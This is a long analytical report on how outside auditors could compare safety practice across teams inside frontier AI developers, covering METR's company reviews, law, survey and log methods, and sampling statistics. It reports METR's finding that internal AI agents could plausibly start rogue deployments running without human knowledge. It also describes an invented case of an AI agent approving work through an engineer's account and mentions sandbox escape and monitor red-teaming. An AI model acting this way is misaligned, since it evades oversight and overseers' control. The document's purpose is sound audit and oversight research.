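The costs are estimates that Brundage and colleagues describe as very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by about the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

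AAL-2 has a serious weakness as a way of measuring differences between teams. An auditor who assumes the sampled areas are representative is already assuming that the other teams are much like the sampled ones and that none is especially weak, so the audit can't test this. One of the paper's example findings at this level is that the company followed its release gate for a particular deployment. That is useful evidence about the deployment, but it doesn't show whether other groups go through the gate.

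AAL-3 removes the problem by letting auditors look anywhere, but it also involves years of continuous monitoring that a comparison of teams may not need. A less demanding arrangement would keep most of AAL-2 and let the auditor choose units from a complete list without the company's advice. If the auditor chooses at random, the sample will differ from the listed units only by chance, regardless of the managers' preferences. The auditor then has to assume only that the list is complete, which the checks described above can partly test.

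The auditor would also need records from before the company announced the visit, since a team with two weeks' notice can correct lapses before the auditor arrives. It would need a way to handle refusals too. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds access without good reason, as financial auditors do. An auditor comparing teams could do the same for individual units, counting any unit withheld without good reason as having failed.

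The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of AI developers. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI doesn't plan to sell audits, but its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, where two of the paper's other authors work. That company could gain if audits became common. These interests are a reason to be careful with the cost and readiness estimates, but they have little bearing on the logic of portfolio blindness.

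A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit the most important risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could cleanly check. This seems right about overall risk, but it is less of a problem for comparing teams, because an auditor can check whether each team monitored its runs without knowing how dangerous an unmonitored run would be. That check would show which teams follow the monitoring rule, but not whether the rule is good enough.

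### METR's pilot with four companies

The best evidence of what developers will accept comes from METR, which tested a company-wide assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers February 16 to March 16 and assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

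Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

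METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. A rogue deployment would be a fleet of agents with no human owner, so an auditor who matches computing jobs to owners when listing units might find one without looking for it.

The pilot avoided some portfolio blindness by covering internal models as well as public ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at its release. But METR assessed each company as a whole and didn't try to rank the teams within it.

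The terms gave METR more independence than it had before. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they received a draft a week before publication and METR made minor edits in response. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR announcing it. Companies could also remove or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

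A comparison of teams could mislead readers if the developer were able to withdraw units silently. A developer with 20 units would be tempted to withdraw the worst, and readers would see a report on 19 fairly good ones. An auditor could prevent this by settling the list of units before the work starts and keeping the right to publish how many dropped out, even if it can't name them.

METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot wasn't designed to hold companies firmly to account.

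An auditor measuring how much safety practice varies between teams would have to compare them, since the comparison would be the audit's main result. Developers might object less to a comparison of their own teams than to one with their rivals, because an internal comparison doesn't help a competitor win customers. Team leaders might object more, and an auditor who needs their cooperation for the next visit would feel much the same pressure that METR describes.

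### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has since worked inside a single developer for much longer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff were at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it.

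The work examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how its teams followed safety rules, but it still gives an idea of the effort an audit would take. Two and a half people spent more than 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, on one main question. Fifteen interviews would be too few to compare 20 teams, especially since one person from the worst team can easily give a better answer than the company average.

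Access to Anthropic's private August risk report revealed a more specific estimate than the public version gave. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

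The public saw much less than METR did. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

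These terms were better than those of a review that METR published two weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a reviewer who sees only a company's own report can't discover a team that the report's writers didn't know about.

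METR doesn't seem to have lost access to Anthropic by criticizing its work. In May 2026, METR (2026) said in a review that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR's staff access three months later. This is only one case, and a developer might react differently to a report that embarrassed particular managers.

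In October, Anthropic made a broader commitment in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and described work with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. The update also said that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

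Giving auditors the same access as an employee should make it much easier to list a developer's units, since an employee can usually search the company's staff directory and much of its code. This access might not cover contractors or an acquired business with separate systems. To cover contractors, the developer would have to write a right of inspection into their contracts.

Redactions may be less of an obstacle when an audit studies how practice varies between teams. For example, the share of each team's runs that had monitoring on reveals very little about how to train a better model. A comparison of teams is still sensitive, though, because a thief could use it to choose which team to target.

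Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. It has six levels of confidentiality, and METR (2026) says that at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, which they discuss by codename. An auditor could reduce the risk further by keeping unit-level results on the developer's machines and taking away only the summary.

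### What the law adds

None of the main AI laws gives an outside auditor the right to compare teams inside a developer. The European Union comes closest, because its AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models that it has been able to use since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents and other information it needs to check compliance. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

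These powers apply to the company and its model. The Commission could ask which teams had left runs unmonitored if it needed that information to check compliance, but the Act doesn't require a developer to keep its records by team.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover research groups and testing contractors. This question may soon matter. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both had disclosed the break-ins during testing. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers such tests.

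The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define who is responsible for serious risks at all levels of the organization, down to the managers of particular research areas or products. These assignments would give an auditor another source for the list of units. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, while Meta refused.

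The Code also asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, staff who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys showing that staff understand the framework and feel comfortable raising concerns. A developer could meet the survey criterion with a good company-wide average even if one team's answers were terrible. If the results were broken down by team, the survey would be close to the safety climate surveys that hospitals use.

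California's SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections, and legislators dropped an earlier draft's requirement for a yearly independent audit. The law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how they make sure staff follow their safety frameworks. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so the law covers internal-only models more clearly than the EU's AI Act.

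SB 53 affects individual teams mainly by protecting whistleblowers, and a member of a team with weak safety practices may be the only person able to report them. But the law protects only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training environments might not qualify, and a contractor's staff probably wouldn't.

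New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Brundage and colleagues judge that both laws fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behavior by AI systems. Both laws place their duties on the developer as a whole, so an auditor who wants to compare teams still needs the developer's consent.

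## Measuring the safety practice of each unit

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with a full list of a developer's units still has to decide what to measure in each one to compare them. The practical options are checks against records, staff surveys, interviews, counts of exceptions and overdue fixes, near-miss reports, and drills. A unit can distort any one of these but would struggle to distort all of them consistently, so disagreements between the results are often the best clue to what is wrong.

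### Ratings of whole companies

Published safety ratings score each AI developer as a whole rather than its individual units. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

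These scores measure what a company promises, not whether it keeps those promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a published report on a model's testing), although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Scores also depend heavily on the evidence used. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a website that looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

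The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses broader evidence. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that range from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protections. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got Fs. The institute relied mainly on public information and on a 35-question survey that only five companies answered. It acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and may undervalue safety culture. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins during testing.

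A company with one terrible unit could get the same grade as a company whose units are all mediocre. Extending these ratings to units would not be easy, because companies rarely publish anything about how particular teams work.

### Turning a rule into something an auditor can check

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to check whether a company follows its safety framework. The paper is about whole companies, but an auditor could apply the same methods to individual units.

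The easiest way to measure a unit's safety practice is to grade its compliance with each commitment as written, for example as "compliant", "partially compliant" or "noncompliant". Outsiders can easily understand the result, but a vague commitment leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment. If two reviewers visit ten units each, some of the apparent differences between units will come from differences between the reviewers.

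A *control framework* replaces each commitment with an outcome and a list of controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that support that outcome. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the outcome is that the safety case for a model stays accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the threat model every quarter. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and marks each one as in place or not.

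A *process maturity framework* grades how well a company runs each process on a scale of 1 to 5. At level 1, the process is informal and people carry it out inconsistently. At level 3, which is often the target, the company has fully defined the process and follows it consistently. Level 5 requires independent confirmation that the process is among the best anywhere.

Controls are probably the best basis for comparing units, because yes-or-no answers depend least on the reviewer's judgment. But they can go out of date quickly at a company that changes its tools every few weeks. Maturity levels adapt better to changing work, but they take more work to set up, and two units can reach level 3 in different ways.

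All three methods test compliance, which Homewood and colleagues distinguish from adequacy, meaning whether the rule itself is good enough.

### Checking required safeguards against records

The most direct way to measure a unit's safety practice is for an auditor to compare a list of the safeguards it must have with system records. This measures what the unit did rather than what its members believe or say. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the kind of gap this check should catch, because a table showing which filters were on for each group's traffic would make it obvious.

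Much of the work of checking logs comes at the start, because units may keep them in different formats and an engineer has to write queries for each. Repeating the check later takes little work. The check also requires access to sensitive data. Homewood and colleagues rate system logs as highly confidential, and under the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, even samples of logs are available only from the second level up.

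A unit can pass the check by producing the record without doing the work. Reviewers may approve things they haven't read, or fill in missing approvals just before the audit. The signs are approvals that take a few seconds, dozens of approvals with nearly the same timestamp, and reviewers who never reject anything. To see these, the auditor needs timestamps from a system that the unit can't edit.

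### Surveys and small teams

A staff survey measures whether people think safety comes first in practice, as in the hospital studies. It takes little staff time, about 83 hours in total if 500 people spend ten minutes each. A team leader can distort the results by hinting that poor scores will bring more audits. The auditor might then see nearly identical answers from everyone, or people agreeing with two statements that contradict each other.

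A survey of a team of three isn't really anonymous, because if all three give the same bad answer, their manager knows what each of them said. Publishing results only for larger groups doesn't always help. If a department of 12 contains a team of nine, anyone who has both averages can work out the average for the other three.

Researchers sometimes use a method called *randomized response* to keep individual answers private. To find out how many people have skipped a review, an auditor asks everyone to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but the auditor can estimate the true share by doubling the amount by which "yes" answers exceed 50%. If a quarter of a group of 100 have skipped a review, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. In a team of four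 with the same share, the standard error is about 48 points, so the result is useless.

For very small units, the auditor has to rely mostly on records and drills. Combining answers from several small teams would protect their members, but it would hide which team had a problem.

### Interviews at several ranks

Interviews can reveal why a unit skips a step and what happens when it falls behind schedule, but they take a lot of time. One-hour interviews with three people in each of 20 units take 60 hours, not including the time needed to compare the interview notes.

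The three people should hold different ranks, because an auditor who interviews only team leads will probably hear that things are going well. *Exploring the safety reporting culture among healthcare practitioners in Saudi hospitals* found that managers and safety staff tended to give more positive answers than healthcare assistants and paramedics, much as managers did at BP's refineries.

Leaders can choose which staff speak to the auditor and coach them beforehand. Coached people tend to use the same phrases and have trouble describing the last time they did the task. The auditor can pick names from the staff list and ask for a *walkthrough*, in which the auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish and notes who did each step.

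People also censor themselves without being coached. Homewood and colleagues write that staff may fear retaliation from managers or coworkers, expect that speaking up will change nothing, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. An admission that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could also be used against it in court. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and suggest that a model's release could be such a reward. This matters particularly when comparing teams, because everyone on a weak team may keep quiet.

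They recommend anonymous reporting channels, private interviews, strong whistleblower protection, and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. They also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance, but these could backfire here, because someone who will lose a bonus if the team scores badly has another reason to hide problems from the auditor.

Employees sometimes tell an outside auditor things they haven't told senior managers. But if the auditor reads internal messages, staff may move sensitive conversations to places that leave no record. A sudden drop in messages about safety problems after the audit begins would be a warning sign of this.

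### Exceptions and overdue fixes

Many companies let a unit break a rule temporarily if someone approves it. The auditor can count these exceptions and measure how long known problems stay unfixed. Both measures show how a unit handles conflicts between safety and its deadlines, and collecting them takes little work if the company tracks exceptions and problems in a ticketing system.

A unit with few exceptions may be following the rule, or it may be breaking the rule without asking. The auditor can tell which by searching the records for departures from the rule and calculating the share that were approved. A unit with 20 departures, all approved in advance, is under better control than one with five departures and no approvals, although someone should ask why the first unit needs so many.

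Overdue fixes are easy to disguise. A unit can close a ticket and open a new one for the same problem, move the due date, or label a serious problem as minor. The ticket's history will usually show these changes. The average time to close a ticket can also be misleading. If a unit fixes nine easy problems in two days each and has left a dangerous one open for 200 days, its average is still two days because the open ticket isn't counted. The auditor should therefore also report the age of the oldest serious problem still open.

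Developers already have some of this information for the company as a whole. Anthropic promises in its safety policy that its regular risk reports will discuss noteworthy cases where it deviated from the safeguards it had described. If it also recorded which unit was responsible for each deviation, an auditor would have a good starting point for measuring each unit's safety practice.

### Near-miss reports

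A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as leaving a sandbox open when no model tries to get out. Reports of near misses are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a unit with many reports may be dangerous or may just report more honestly, and a unit can improve its figures by not reporting.

English regulators used hospitals' incident reporting rates to help judge their safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) found no significant link between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate. Reporting rates were somewhat higher where staff said the hospital encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), and somewhat lower where staff said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to assess hospital safety.

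These correlations are weak, so much of the variation must have other causes. Some other surveys don't fit the idea that fear reduces reporting. *Patient safety culture in a university hospital emergency department in Switzerland* compares its results with those from three other countries, and the American hospitals scored highest for how often staff reported errors but lowest for avoiding punishment. In *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses*, a survey in Jeddah, respondents who had reported more than 21 events tended to rate safety culture worse than those who had reported none. Perhaps they reported more because they worked in more dangerous places.

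A lack of incident reports is just as ambiguous. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* found that most doctors and nurses in a Lebanese sample had reported nothing in a year, and that staff seemed uneasy about reporting errors. But a small team may have no reports by chance. In *Patient safety culture in resource-limited healthcare settings*, 56% of staff had never reported an incident in the past year. If the same were true at an AI developer, and people reported independently, a team of three would have about an 18% chance of filing no reports in a year, compared with about 0.3% for a team of ten.

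To tell whether a unit reports many near misses because its work is dangerous or because it reports honestly, the auditor has to find some near misses without the unit's help, for instance by scanning logs, and check what share of them the unit reported. As with the two lists of units, the auditor can then divide the unit's total reports by that share to estimate how many near misses it had. The estimate will be too low if the auditor tends to find the same near misses that the unit tends to report.

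### Drills and planted errors

A drill tests whether a safeguard works when people don't know about the test. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could send each unit a realistic alert and see whether staff meet the company's 30-minute deadline. To test reviewers, the auditor could plant a harmless fault, such as a training environment whose grader receives a dummy copy of the model's reasoning, and see who notices. Developers already run some tests like these. Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview covers red-teaming of its reinforcement-learning monitoring, meaning deliberate attempts to defeat it.

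Drills take few hours but have risks. If somebody forgets to remove a planted fault, it becomes a real one, so a person outside the unit must keep a list of planted faults, and the environment must be unable to train a real model. People would also learn to ignore alerts if too many were false.

Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, so drills that use planted faults should come without warning. If somebody tips off a unit, or the planted faults have a recognizable style, the unit can still catch nearly all of them while missing many real ones. Copying real faults from other units makes the planted ones harder to recognize as planted.

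### Units with different hazards

A team that stores model weights and a team that writes a chatbot's help pages don't need the same safeguards. Suppose the storage team has nine of the 12 safeguards it needs, and the help-page team has all four it needs. Counting safeguards would put the storage team ahead, even though it meets only 75% of its requirements and the help-page team meets 100%.

Even a percentage score can hide the most important failure. If one of the storage team's three missing safeguards is the one that stops people from copying the weights, the nine it has don't make up for it. The auditor can name a few essential safeguards for each hazard and fail any unit that lacks any of them, whatever its overall score.

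Someone outside the unit has to decide which safeguards apply to it, because a unit can raise its score by calling itself low-risk. Access records help to identify units that have done this, for example by showing that a unit labeled low-risk can copy model weights or run models with internet access.

### One rule in three invented units

After the break-ins during testing, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and kept some of them paused until someone had reviewed them by hand. Suppose a developer makes it a standing rule that someone who didn't build an environment must review it before any model trains in it. The auditor turns the rule into four measures and applies them to three units over one quarter.

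| | Coding unit | Office unit | Web unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 | 15 | 3, plus AI agents that build environments |
| Internet access for models in training | No | No | Yes |
| Environments approved before first use | 196 of 200 (98%) | 102 of 120 (85%) | 144 of 150 (96%) |
| Staff who say review always comes first | 11 of 12 | 9 of 15 | Too few to survey |
| Near misses reported | 2 | 18 | 0 |
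| Planted faults that reviewers caught | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The office unit looks worst on approvals and in the survey, and it has by far the most near misses, but its reviewers caught the most planted faults.

The auditor starts with the coding unit, where reviewers approved nearly everything on time but missed seven of ten planted faults. According to the timestamps, they approved 150 of the 196 environments in under a minute each. The planted faults may have been unusually hard to see, so the auditor carefully rechecks 30 approved environments and finds real faults in six. In interviews, two junior engineers say they sometimes have 40 reviews to finish in a day. The unit's survey answers were honest, because review does come first, but it isn't thorough enough to catch much.

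In the office unit, 18 environments (15%) had no approval before use. Twelve were small edits with an approved exception that allowed review within two days, and according to the records, those reviews took place. The team lead had rushed out the other six before a deadline, without permission. Several people had objected, which explains the poor survey result. The unit therefore broke the rule in 5% of its environments.

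Next, the auditor scans the logs for near misses and finds ten in the office unit, which had reported nine of them. The office unit filed 18 reports in all, so the auditor estimates that it had about 20 near misses (18/0.9). The auditor finds 20 in the coding unit, which had reported only one of them. That unit filed two reports in all, so the auditor estimates that it had about 40 (2/0.05). That is about 17 near misses per 100 environments in the office unit and 20 in the coding unit, so the office unit reported nine times as many mainly because it was more honest. The estimate for the coding unit is very rough because it depends on a single reported case.

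The scan also finds eight near misses in the web unit, which had reported none. Its AI agents had written them to a file that nobody read. In the approval records, 90 of the 144 approvals came from an AI agent using an engineer's account, so people had reviewed only 54 of the 150 environments, or 36%.

To combine the measures, the auditor multiplies the share of environments reviewed before use by the share of planted faults that reviewers caught. The result is an estimate of the chance that a unit stops a faulty environment in time, and it is about 29% for the coding unit, 77% for the office unit and 58% for the web unit. This assumes that planted faults resemble real ones and that unreviewed environments are no more likely to be faulty than reviewed ones. The web unit broke the rule most often, but its reviews, mostly by AI, seem to stop more faults than the coding unit's.

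The web unit's environments are also more dangerous, because a model that gets out of control there could reach other organizations' systems. Before seeing any results, the auditor set a minimum of 70% for environments without internet access and 95% for those with it. The office unit passes, while the coding unit falls 41 points short and the web unit 37. Each unit had only ten planted faults, so the auditor can't be sure whether the coding unit or the web unit is further below its minimum, but would probably deal with the web unit first because a fault there could do more harm.

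## Choosing sample sizes and ranking units fairly

Ten planted faults per unit were too few to compare the units reliably. An auditor who can't check everything has to decide how much of each unit's work to check, how many units to visit, and how far to trust a score from a few people.

### How many items to check

Suppose a fraction p of a unit's work has a fault. If an auditor picks n items at random, the chance that none of them has the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty item, the auditor sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

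n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

When p is small, n is roughly 3/p. The table applies the formula to training attempts whose grader saw the model's reasoning.

| Share of attempts with the fault | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's first estimate for Mythos Preview) | 36 | 99.98% |
| 1.5% (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 199 | 78% |
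| 0.1% (the level Anthropic aims to stay below) | 2,995 | 10% |
| 0.01% (the upper limit Anthropic gave for the small Opus 4.6 error) | About 30,000 | 1% |

Redwood Research suggested auditing 100 random samples. An audit of that size would miss a fault that affects 8% of samples only about once in 4,000 tries, but it would miss one that affects 0.01% of samples 99 times out of 100. Redwood accepts that the rarer fault would have been harder to spot this way.

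The formula assumes that the reviewer recognizes every fault. If the reviewer doesn't know the rule, no sample is big enough, and Redwood's suggestion applies only if someone has clearly told the reviewer to look for exposed reasoning. If a reviewer notices only a share s of faults, the auditor should replace p with s × p. A reviewer who catches 30% of faults, as in the invented coding unit, would need 124 samples instead of 36 to find the 8% fault.

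The samples also have to be spread across the training run. Suppose the auditor picks ten environments at random and reads ten attempts from each. If 8% of environments are faulty and the rest are fine, reading more attempts from the same environment adds nothing, so the 100 attempts count as only ten samples. The chance of finding the fault is then 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

For rare faults, it is better to have a program check everything, as OpenAI did when it scanned its past training runs. A scan finds only the kinds of fault it was built to recognize, so the auditor should also read a random sample of the items it passed. If the auditor reads 300 of these and finds no faults, probably fewer than 1% of the passed items are faulty.

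That last step uses the formula in reverse and gives the same 3/n limit as the earlier comparison with submarine fleets. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this limit to surgeons who report operations without complications. An auditor who finds no faults in 100 items can conclude only that the fault rate is probably below 3%.

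This upper limit is not an estimate of the fault rate. Suppose an auditor finds no faults in 30 items from a small unit and none in 300 from a large one. The limits are 10% and 1%, but this is no evidence that the small unit is ten times worse. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits as cautious estimates can backfire in later calculations. They recommend combining the sample with whatever else is known, such as the fault rates of similar units. The auditor should publish what it assumed about the fault rate before sampling, since a developer would benefit from a favorable assumption.

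### How many units to visit

A unit may produce millions of training attempts, but a developer has only a few dozen units. If one of 40 units is weak and the auditor visits 10 at random, the chance of finding it is 10/40, or 25%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to visit 38.

The odds are better if several units are weak. With four weak units, the chance that ten random visits miss them all is:

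(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

The auditor therefore has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four weak units, and would need 21 visits to reach 95%. But finding one doesn't identify the other three.

Random visits are thus a poor way to find a single weak unit. It usually makes more sense to run a quick check on all 40 units, such as a search of their logs, and make the more time-consuming visits to only some of them.

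### Choosing units by hazard or by group

An auditor can improve on random visits by using information about which units are more hazardous. Suppose the auditor marks ten of the 40 units as high-hazard, perhaps because those units can copy model weights. The table shows the chance of finding the single weak unit with ten visits. In the mixed plan, the auditor visits seven of the marked units and three of the other 30, choosing at random within each group.

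| Chance that the weak unit is one of the ten marked | Ten random visits | All ten marked units | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 70% | 52% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 16% |
| 0% | 25% | 0% | 10% |

Choosing units by how hazardous they seem could easily lead an auditor away from the weak ones, because managers tend to watch dangerous units most closely. For example, Anthropic's security drive in spring 2026 covered its own computing clusters but overlooked tests run by contractors. An auditor who visits only the units marked as hazardous would never discover a mistake in the marking. Auditors still have a good reason to visit dangerous units more often, since a fault there does more harm.

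The same choice comes up within a training run. Redwood suggests that some auditing should focus on the most influential parts of training, such as the end. If an error affected 0.01% of a training run and every fault fell in the last 1%, the error rate there would be 1%, and 299 samples from that part would be enough. If the faults all came earlier, sampling the end would never reveal them.

Choosing units by group reduces the risk of missing a weakness that a whole group shares. Suppose four of the 40 units are contractors. Ten random visits would leave out all four about 30% of the time. If the auditor instead randomly picks one contractor and nine of the other 36 units, the visits are certain to encounter any weakness that all the contractors share. If only one unit is weak, grouping doesn't lower the chance of finding it, which is still 25% whether the unit is a contractor (1/4) or not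 (9/36).

### The square-root rule

Companies that certify organizations with many sites, such as bank branches, have a standard rule for how many sites to visit. The rule comes from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which set requirements for certification bodies around the world. The June 2023 version of its multi-site rules (IAF, 2023) sets the minimum for a first audit at the square root of the number of sites, rounded up, and the minimum for annual follow-up audits at 0.6 times the square root. IAF closed at the start of 2026, but the document remains valid until further notice under IAF's *GA Resolutions*.

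Under the rule, auditors are less likely to find an organization's worst site the more sites it has. For 40 sites, they must visit seven, and would find a single weak site 17.5% of the time. In one of IAF's examples, an organization has 1,700 local branches and auditors must visit 42, so they would find a single weak branch about 2.5% of the time.

The rule works much better for averages, because the precision of an average depends mainly on the number of sites sampled, not the number in the organization. If site scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average is about 3.5 points for a sample of seven sites out of 40, and about 1.5 points for 42 out of 1,700. The larger organization therefore gets a more precise average, even though its sample is less likely to include its weakest site.

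IAF's rules partly allow for this. At least a quarter of the sample must be random, and the auditor chooses the rest to be as different from one another as possible, taking into account complaints and earlier audit results. Riskier work requires a larger sample. If any site has a major failure to meet the standard, the whole organization can't be certified until it corrects the problem, and it can't avoid this by dropping the site from the application. Certification therefore follows the weakest-link rule, even though the minimum sample would usually miss the weakest site.

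IAF allows sampling only among sites that do very similar work. Where sites do different work, the first audit has to cover all of them, and auditors have to visit 30% of them in each following year. NABCB, an Indian accreditation board, includes the same restriction in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which it uses for bodies that certify AI management systems.

Anthropic (2025) announced that it had accredited certification of this kind under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But under the multi-site rules, a site is a place rather than a team, so 40 teams in one building could count as a single site. An auditor who treats each team as a site should conclude that most teams' work differs too much for the square-root rule to apply.

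### Why the lowest score often comes from a small unit

Suppose 40 units are equally safe, and people in the same unit give survey answers with a standard deviation of 15 points. Ten of the units have three members each, and the other 30 have 30 members each. By chance alone, the average score of a three-person unit will vary with a standard deviation of about 8.7 points, compared with 2.7 for a 30-person unit. The lowest of the small units will typically score about 13 points below the true average, and the lowest of the large ones only about 6 below. The lowest-ranked unit will therefore nearly always be a small one, as will the highest-ranked unit.

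Statisticians correct for this by *shrinkage*, which moves each unit's score toward the average, and moves it further when the score comes from fewer people. The best estimate of a unit's true distance from the average is its measured distance multiplied by a weight:

weight = real variance between units ÷ (real variance between units + chance variance in the unit's score)

The chance variance is the variance between people in the same unit divided by n, the number who answered. Using the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation that lies between units, the same weight is:

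weight = n × ICC ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.10 and ten respondents in a unit, the weight is 1/1.9, or 0.53. If that unit scores 20 points below average, the best estimate of its true score is about 10.5 points below average.

| People who answered | Weight at an ICC of 0.10 | Best estimate for a unit measured 20 points below average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 5.0 points below |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10.5 points below |
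| 30 | 0.77 | 15.4 points below |
| 100 | 0.92 | 18.3 points below |

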